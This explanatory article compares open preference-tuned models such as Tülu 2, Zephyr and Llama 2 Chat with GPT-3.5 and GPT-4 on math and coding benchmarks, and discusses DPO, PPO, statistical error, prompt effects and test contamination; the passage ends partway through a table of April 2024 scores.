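# Reasoning, math and coding performance of open preference-tuned models compared with closed assistants

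## What is preference tuning, and which tests measure math and coding skill?

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like that one more likely. The two answers are called a preference pair, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through this stage, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

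During 2023 and 2024, research groups and smaller companies applied preference tuning to models that anyone could download. Some of the resulting models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in ratings of chat quality, but they scored below it on school mathematics and short programming exercises, and further below GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed assistants, which OpenAI offers only as a service without publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Preference tuning may have reduced the open models' skills, or it may have had no effect on skills that earlier training had already limited. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what goes into each stage of training and what each test counts as a correct answer.

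### Training Tülu 2, stage by stage

Tülu 2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (parameters). It is convenient to follow because its makers published everything they added.

It began as Llama 2, a base model from Meta. A base model has been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text and code, but it has not been trained as an assistant. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens of text from publicly available sources. This took 184,320 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter version and about 1.7 million for the 70-billion-parameter version.

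Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came next. The network still predicts tokens, but now it learns to imitate example answers. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled 326,154 examples to train Tülu 2. The largest block is about 114,000 conversations that users had shared from chat services. Another 50,000 examples contain a chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out before the final answer, and some 20,000 deal with code. The chain-of-thought block includes the training problems of GSM8K, one of the math tests described below, so Tülu 2 was trained on that style of problem before preference tuning began. For the first Tülu, described in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) counted prediction errors only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model learned to write replies rather than to predict what users would ask.

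For the last stage, the Tülu 2 team borrowed a recipe from Zephyr, a slightly earlier model by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023). The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from other language models. GPT-4 graded every answer on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. The answer with the highest average grade became "chosen", and a random one of the other three became "rejected". Tunstall and colleagues preferred a random answer to the worst one because it made the pairs more varied and harder. The chosen solution to a math problem is therefore the one GPT-4 graded highest, and no one checked it against an answer key or ran any code.

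Preference tuning takes little compute. Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or at most 64 GPU hours, about 1/3,000 of what Meta used to pretrain a Llama 2 model of similar size. We can't infer from this how much skill preference tuning can add, since a short run might bring out an ability the base model already has.

### The reward model, PPO and DPO

The older way to use preference pairs goes through a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Its training minimises this loss:

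$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

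Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can push the language model towards high scores. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the goal it pursues is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The average now runs over answers that $\pi_\theta$ has just produced. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $\pi_\theta$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability,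 and positive otherwise. An answer that is twice as probable under $\pi_\theta$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is multiplied by $\beta$ and subtracted from the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward falls by 0.07 points.

The penalty is needed because a reward model gives reliable scores only for the kind of answer it saw in training. Without the penalty, a language model trained to maximize the score can drift toward text for which the scores mean little. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

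Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the PPO goal has an exact best solution, which one can write down:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

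$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward-model loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive if training has made answer $y$ more probable and negative if it has made it less so. The DPO loss is then

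$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The other symbols have the same meaning as before. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen answer 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one half as probable. The logarithms are then 0.41 and −0.69, their difference is 1.10, and the loss falls to 0.64 at Zephyr's setting of $\beta = 0.1$. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight. The loss can be written in four lines of code.

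PPO and DPO both start with stored preference pairs. PPO uses the pairs only to train a reward model, which then scores new answers that the language model generates for each prompt. In DPO, the language model generates nothing during training. It only computes the probabilities of two answers already in the dataset, and for Tülu 2 and Zephyr, other models had written those answers. (Rafailov and colleagues preferred to sample the pairs from the reference model itself, but they expected people to reuse public datasets.) If a model often drops minus signs, the error appears in the answers it generates during PPO, and the reward model can penalize it if it is good enough at algebra to detect the error. DPO corrects the error directly only if a stored answer happens to contain it.

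DPO takes less work because it doesn't require training a reward model and skips the slow step of generating text during training. Ivison and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison, suspect that DPO's fixed data may limit what the model can explore.

### Who built the open models, and how open they were

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, when most open "aligned" models had gone no further than SFT. Researchers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked, according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training. Lambert, who co-authored both Zephyr and Tülu 2, credits them, among others, with opening the field.

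| Model | Builder | Base model | Preference data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | Meta | Llama 2 | Human comparisons | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Zephyr (2023) | Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | DPO |
| Tülu 2+DPO (2023) | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Llama 2 | UltraFeedback | DPO |
| Starling (2023) | UC Berkeley | Mistral 7B, by way of the chat model OpenChat 3.5 | Nectar | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback |

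Llama 2 Chat stands out for its use of human annotations, which number more than one million according to *IterAlign* (2024). Rejection sampling, listed in its table row, means generating several answers and training on the one that the reward model scores highest. Starling's Nectar dataset instead contains 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons that The Decoder describes as AI feedback.

Closed assistants also helped create the training data for open models. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues for Zephyr's SFT stage, and GPT-4 graded its preference data. A model trained on all 1.47 million dialogues picked up the habit of opening answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so Tunstall and colleagues filtered the set down to about 200,000.

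"Open" covers different degrees of disclosure. With open weights, anyone can download the trained network, run it and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its pretraining data, tuning data and code, so another group could repeat the work from the beginning. Llama 2 has open weights, but Meta described the pretraining text only as a new mix of publicly available data. The Tülu 2 team released its models, tuning data, and training and evaluation code, but the models are built on Llama 2, so the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage, remains undisclosed. The European Open Source AI Index rates these components separately. Its entry for Starling lists Nectar as available and the base model's data as undisclosed, although it names Llama 2 as the base where The Decoder names Mistral 7B. Licences can also limit how a model is used. Hugging Face's model card, *Starling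 LM 7B alpha*, restricts the model to non-commercial use.

Of the missing information, the pretraining data matters most for interpreting math and coding scores. Without it, no outsider can measure how much mathematics a base model was trained on or search the training text for test questions, a problem called contamination.

### Tests of math and code

GSM8K is the usual test of simple mathematics. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. Only the final number counts. To test Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues put eight worked examples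 in the prompt and took the last number in the reply as the answer. A reply can therefore pass with faulty reasoning if it ends on 18, or fail despite a correct solution if a later remark contains another number.

The written steps matter a lot, even though they aren't graded. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer without writing steps first, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

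*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can do more than repeat solutions to familiar problems. It contains eight altered versions of every GSM8K test question, 10,552 in all, with changes such as different numbers or an added irrelevant detail.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder test. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model has to work out how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. The model has to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares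 it with the reference answer, treating forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

BIG-Bench Hard, a broader test of reasoning, has 6,511 questions in 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). By 2025, however, the best models scored above 90% (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, 2025).

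The standard coding test is HumanEval, which the Tülu papers call Codex-Eval to avoid confusion with their own evaluation by human raters. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because the public code they trained on already contained solutions to many existing exercises. The model is given the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and must write the rest. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. A program then runs the code against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the attempt fails if any test fails. A companion test, MBPP, has 974 short Python tasks for beginners, each with three unit tests. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program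 Synthesis with Large Language Models*, set aside 500 of these tasks for testing.

Scores on HumanEval come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs is correct. Running exactly $k$ samples per problem gives a jumpy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ (they used 200), count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

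$C(n,k)$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$, and $C(n-c,k)$ is the number of ways to pick only failures, so the fraction is the chance that all $k$ picks fail. The test score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model writes 20 programs for a problem and 2 of them work. For $k=1$, the formula gives 1 − 18/20, or 10%. For $k=10$, 43,758 of the 184,756 possible picks contain no working program, so pass@10 is about 76%. Estimating pass@10 from the 10% success rate as $1 - 0.9^{10}$ gives only 65%, and Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is biased.

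A model that solves a problem one time in ten looks weak on pass@1 but rather good on pass@10. Touvron and colleagues report a HumanEval pass@1 of 29.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, while the Tülu 2 team reports a pass@10 of 60.1% for the same model.

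## How large must a difference in scores be to count?

A model that scores 50% on HumanEval solves 82 of the 164 problems. On another 164 problems of the same difficulty, it might solve 77 or 88 with no change in skill. A different prompt, or a different program for reading the answers, can move the score much further. So a change of a few points after preference tuning may not be due to the tuning.

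### Sampling error

If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far the measured score tends to fall from the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. At $p = 0.5$, it is 3.9 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.4 on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. It shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%, falling to 2.3 points at 90% on HumanEval. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score covers the true value about 95% of the time, so for a score of 50% on HumanEval the range is 42% to 58%.

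The difference between two models' scores includes the error in each. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 5.5 points on HumanEval. The models then have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual threshold, a gap that chance alone would produce one time in twenty.

Usually, though, both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose tuning turns $b$ wrong answers into right ones and $c$ right answers into wrong ones. The standard error of the change is then

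$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

A gain of seven questions out of 200 is 3.5 points. If the model gained seven questions and lost none, the standard error is 1.3 points and the gain is probably real. If it gained 27 and lost 20, the standard error is 3.4 points and the gain could easily be luck. The average scores are the same in both cases, which is one reason *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish pairwise differences with their standard errors.

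Most papers on open models give only average scores. For those cases, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models of similar accuracy answer the same questions once each, the error of the difference between their scores is about as large as the error of a single score. The table applies this rule at 50% accuracy.

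| Test | Questions | Standard error | Difference needed, same questions | Difference needed, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 8 | 11 |
| GSM8K, random subset | 200 | 3.5 | 7 | 10 |
| GSM8K, full test | 1,319 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| MATH, full test | 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging over many attempts removes the second part. Wang estimates that this lowers the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

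The 200-question row is included because Tülu 2 was almost certainly tested on only 200 GSM8K questions. Every GSM8K score that Ivison and colleagues report for it ends in .0 or .5, which would be very unlikely with all 1,319 questions, each worth 0.08 points. Their appendix mentions no subset, but they reuse the evaluation framework of the first Tülu, for which Wang and colleagues drew 200 of the problems at random to save time. Wang and colleagues found that the subset gave scores similar to the full test. That may be true on average, but the error is still 2.5 times as large as on the full test. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2's drop from 73.0% to 71.5% after DPO amounts to three fewer correct answers.

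### Prompts and answer formats

The formula covers only random sampling error, not the effects of choices built into the harness, the program that assembles the prompts, collects the replies and scores them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

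Some of these choices have large effects. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. It scored 92.5% when the examples included reasoning and 35.0% when they gave only the answer. ChatGPT scored 76.0% and 32.5% under the same conditions. On HumanEval, the choice of pass@1 or pass@10 changes the relative gap between models. The original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model, reached about a third of ChatGPT's score at pass@1 (23.5% against 72.2%) and more than half of it at pass@10 (46.9% against 88.4%).

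The number of worked examples can matter very little. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used five and the Tülu team used eight, yet their GSM8K scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model are 55.2% and 55.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second prompt, with eight examples from outside GSM8K and a different phrase to introduce the final answer. With that prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a specialist math model, rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, while a May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.5% to 80.2% and GPT-3.5 fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Because these changes differ in size and direction, no fixed correction can convert scores from one prompt to the other. The limit on reply length also matters. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models were reaching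 the limit before they gave an answer.

Chat templates complicate before-and-after comparisons. A template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's during tuning. A base model has not been trained on these markers as a chat format. On a test of toxic language, for example, Wang and colleagues put the prompt in the template for tuned models and left it bare for base models. That is sensible, but it means that the prompts differ as well as the training when the two scores are compared.

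Finally, a score depends on the program that finds the answer in each reply. *FAER* (2026) used two different programs to score the same stored replies from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to 512 GSM8K training problems. Changing the program alone raised the measured accuracy.

The same problem may explain part of a drop in scores reported in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). A version of Mistral 7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K after SFT, 30.4% after ordinary DPO, and 14.5% after Selective DPO, which trains only on the half of the preference pairs that are easiest to learn. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the last score. Mathematical prompts are often among the difficult pairs that the method discards, so the model trained on fewer of them. GSM8K's scorer also required the number to follow a row of # signs, and the model often got no credit for a correct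 answer because it put the answer in a conversational sentence.

I find the format explanation plausible, but I can't tell how many of the lost points it accounts for without a count of the correct answers the scorer rejected.

Training on 60% of the data, which added back some harder pairs, raised the score to 28.6%, but those pairs could have restored either the skill or the format. Three other models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) stayed within two points of their SFT scores under the same scoring rule, so the rule lowers the score only when a model has stopped following the format. This explanation concerns Selective DPO, and may or may not account for the ten points lost under ordinary DPO or for similar drops with variants such as SimPO. Rescoring the saved replies by their last number, as the Tülu team does, would show how much of each drop is due to formatting.

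### Practice problems and leaked tests

Training on GSM8K's training problems is legitimate, but it changes what the score means, because a model that has practiced on thousands of similar problems has an advantage over one that has not. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on chain-of-thought data alone, and its GSM8K score rose from 14.5% to 40.0%, far more than sampling error could explain. Ivison and colleagues later halved the amount of this data, which includes the GSM8K training set, and at 13 billion parameters the score fell from 53.0% to 46.0%. They think the smaller share of chain-of-thought examples probably caused the drop.

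The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that OpenAI also mixed part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets into GPT-4's pretraining data. Both sides of the comparison had therefore been trained on problems of this kind, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether to the same extent.

Leaked test questions are more serious, because a model can recall an answer without working it out. The Tülu 2 team found one overlap in its preference data, UltraFeedback, which contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The team left that test out of the affected comparisons. It could not rule out that the GPT models had been trained on the benchmarks.

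### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, commissioned a new test to look for the effects of leaks. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using a language model. One new problem asks at what share price Lee would make 24 dollars if he bought six shares at 40 dollars each (the answer is 44). Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 remained after an independent second solution and a quality audit. The team then discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

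They checked in three ways that GSM1k matches GSM8K. Other annotators, shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k seems no harder for humans. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older language models whose training data predates GSM8K, also scored about the same on both tests.

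| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 39.1 | 36.4 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 55.2 | 54.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded scores. The two tests contain different questions, so their results can't be paired, and a change has to reach about 4 points near 50% accuracy to count. Yi and Llama 3 8B meet that threshold, but Mistral 7B doesn't. The study's printed p-values are half as large as they should be. Zhang and colleagues describe a two-tailed test, which allows for changes in both directions, but the printed values fit a one-tailed test. For example, Yi-34B-Chat's drop of 3.5 points has a printed p-value of 0.030 that should be 0.060. With the correction, 17 of the 63 models still do significantly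 worse on GSM1k, where chance would produce one or two.

Llama 2 70B trails GPT-3.5 by 20.8 points on GSM8K and 20.6 on GSM1k, so leaked questions explain essentially none of that gap. Mistral 7B's gap with GPT-3.5 is slightly larger on GSM1k, at 38.6 points compared with 36.9 on GSM8K. Tülu 2 and Zephyr were tuned from these base models, and the tuning could have introduced other leaks.

It is less clear why some models do worse on the new problems. Models that assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test also tend to drop more, which suggests some memorization, but the rank correlation is only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also overfit by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. The prompt also affects the size of the drop. With the second prompt, the Llama 3 8B base model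 drops 1.3 points instead of 5.4. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that GSM1k may also be harder in some respect that its makers did not match.

The closest thing to a replication concerns a related test, GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. Its makers reported lower scores on the variants across 25 models. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, using statistics that account for variants of the same question not being independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers, and controlling for this removed the effect in half of those cases. GSM1k's makers matched the size of the answers, which addresses part of this problem, but the questions could still contain larger numbers.

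### Which GPT-3.5?

A company can replace a closed model while keeping its name, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at this task. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code in June than in March. In *ChatLog* (2023), which follows ChatGPT month by month, ChatGPT's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April.

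GPT-3.5's math and coding scores changed much less in the Tülu 2 comparison. Ivison and colleagues report that between the versions of March 1 and June 13, 2023, its score went from 76.0% to 76.5% on GSM8K and from 88.4% to 88.0% on HumanEval at pass@10. But its chat rating rose from 83.6% to 91.8% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. An open model rated 87% would beat the March version and lose to the June one. A GPT-3.5 score should be reported with its version number, or at least the date of the test if the source gives only the product name.

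### Checking a reported difference

A difference in scores counts if the same harness produced both scores, with the same prompt and number of attempts, and if the difference is larger than the error for that number of questions. The Tülu team compared the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after DPO with the March version of GPT-3.5 on the same tests. On GSM8K, Tülu 2 scored 71.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 76.0%. With 200 questions at that accuracy, the difference would have to be about 6 points to count, so 4.5 points doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was better at math. On HumanEval, Tülu 2 scored 68.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 88.4%. This 19.5-point difference exceeds even the stricter threshold of 11 points.

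## How far behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the open models in 2023 and 2024?

In May 2023, the month the DPO paper appeared, the strongest open language model was LLaMA 65B, a base model and the predecessor of Llama 2. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou et al., 2023) lists its scores as 50.9% on GSM8K, 10.6% on MATH and 23.7% on HumanEval, compared with 92.0%, 42.5% and 67.0% for GPT-4.

Fu and colleagues thought better tuning might bring LLaMA 65B level with GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% and code-davinci-002, which they identify as the base model of the GPT-3.5 family, scored 64.5%. If OpenAI had turned code-davinci-002 into GPT-3.5 through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, open groups might get a similar result from LLaMA 65B. But the gap was much wider in math and coding. Code-davinci-002 scored 66.6% on GSM8K and 47.0% on HumanEval,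 twice LLaMA's coding score.

### Tülu 2, Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr in November 2023

Six months later, open groups had preference-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues ran several of them on the same tests as the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Besides AlpacaEval, they used a second chat test, MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. The other columns are percentages.

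| Model (scores from November 2023) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval, pass@10 | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 9.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 8.39 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 71.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 95.1 | 7.89 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 59.0 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 94.5 | 6.86 |
| Zephyr 7B | 28.0 | 44.9 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 7.35 |

Tülu 2+DPO scored 3.3 points higher than GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval. That lead is probably real, since the margin of error is 2 or 3 points with 805 prompts and these win rates. In math and coding, Tülu 2+DPO trailed this version of GPT-3.5 by about as much as it had trailed the March version. The gap was 19.1 points on HumanEval and 5 points on GSM8K, though the GSM8K gap is inconclusive. GPT-4's 23.5-point lead on GSM8K is far outside the margin of error.

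Llama 2 Chat had a wider split between its AlpacaEval results and its math and coding results. It also beat both closed models on AlpacaEval, but trailed GPT-3.5 by 17.5 points on GSM8K and 35.9 on HumanEval. Zephyr had a higher win rate than the March version of GPT-3.5 (86.3% against 83.6%), but little more than a third of its GSM8K score.

GPT-4 has no lead over GPT-3.5 in the HumanEval column because the test allows ten attempts per problem (pass@10), which is enough for both models to solve nearly nine problems in ten. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports single-attempt scores of 84.1% for GPT-4 and 76.2% for GPT-3.5. The pass@10 scores are therefore a poor measure of how far the open models were behind GPT-4.

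Tülu 2+DPO scored half a point below GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, entirely because of its lower scores in coding and math. It scored 4.70 in coding and 4.65 in math, while GPT-3.5 scored 7.05 in both. Across the other six categories, which include writing, role-play and the humanities, Tülu 2+DPO averaged 8.96, slightly above GPT-3.5's 8.83.

Each category grade is based on only about 20 answers, so it is a rough measure. For example, GPT-3.5's math grade rose from 5.20 to 7.05 between its March and June versions, while its GSM8K score hardly changed. The low coding grade is easier to trust because HumanEval also shows weak coding performance.

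### Why AlpacaEval missed the gap

The same version of GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. It gave low grades to weak math and coding answers on MT-Bench, but had fewer chances to do so on AlpacaEval, whose 805 prompts come from collections of general requests to an assistant. Wang and colleagues list the sources as the Self-Instruct test set (252 prompts), Open Assistant (188), Koala (156), Anthropic's helpfulness data (129) and Vicuna (80). None of these is a math or coding benchmark, so a model can be poor at programming and lose very little on AlpacaEval.

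The choice of opponent also compresses the scores. Every model was compared with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, which lost more than 90% of the time to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two 70-billion-parameter models in the table. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so strong models score close together near the top. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had win rates of 91.8% and 91.2%, although GPT-4 scored 18.5 points higher on GSM8K. A higher win rate against text-davinci-003 also doesn't establish that Tülu 2 would beat GPT-4 in a direct comparison.

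GPT-4, as the judge, may also have favored longer answers. Wang and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on different datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between their win rates and the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. They doubt that GPT-4 judged by token count alone, and a correlation across a dozen or so models can't show whether length itself raised the win rates, since datasets with longer answers may also be better. Still, some of the scores fit the pattern. Zephyr's answers were 2.5 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's answers grew by 69% between March and June 2023, when its win rate rose without a matching gain in skill. But length doesn't explain why Tülu 2+DPO beat the June version of GPT-3.5, because their answers were equally long on average.

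A preference between two answers also leaves open whether either one is right. Wang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Tülu, trained partly on answers from OpenAI models, with a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on data written by people. The larger model was much better at the skill tests:

| Model (scores from 2023) | GSM8K | HumanEval, pass@10 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 7B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
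| 65B model, human-written data | 60.0 | 44.6 | 43.4 |

GPT-4 nevertheless gave the smaller model the higher win rate. Human raters ranked the larger model higher when they judged each answer on its own. They could accept an answer only if it met the request, contained no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. The raters, who were researchers and students, also found a clear gap between the 65-billion-parameter Tülu and ChatGPT. This suggests that part of the problem was comparing answers with each other, and that it is more useful to judge whether each answer is good enough.

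Coding specialists showed the opposite pattern, with strong coding scores but weaker AlpacaEval results. Ivison and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Code Tülu 2, from a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on code. It scored 68.9% on HumanEval, matching the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2+DPO, but won only 58.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so its AlpacaEval score was a poor guide to its coding ability.

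### Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen by April 2024

In April 2024, Yuan, Cui and colleagues published a broader comparison in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, alongside their Eurus models. It includes three larger open chat models released since Tülu 2: Mixtral 8x7B Instruct from the French company Mistral AI, DeepSeek 67B Chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen1.5 72B Chat from Alibaba. Mistral AI and DeepSeek used DPO. Alibaba's Qwen team used both DPO and PPO, and reported on the model card that DPO had improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

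HumanEval scores are now pass@1, so they are not comparable with the pass@10 scores above.

| Model (scores from April 2024) | Preference method | HumanEval, pass@1 | MATH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 85.4 | 69.7 | 8.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 76.8 | 37.8 | 7.94 |
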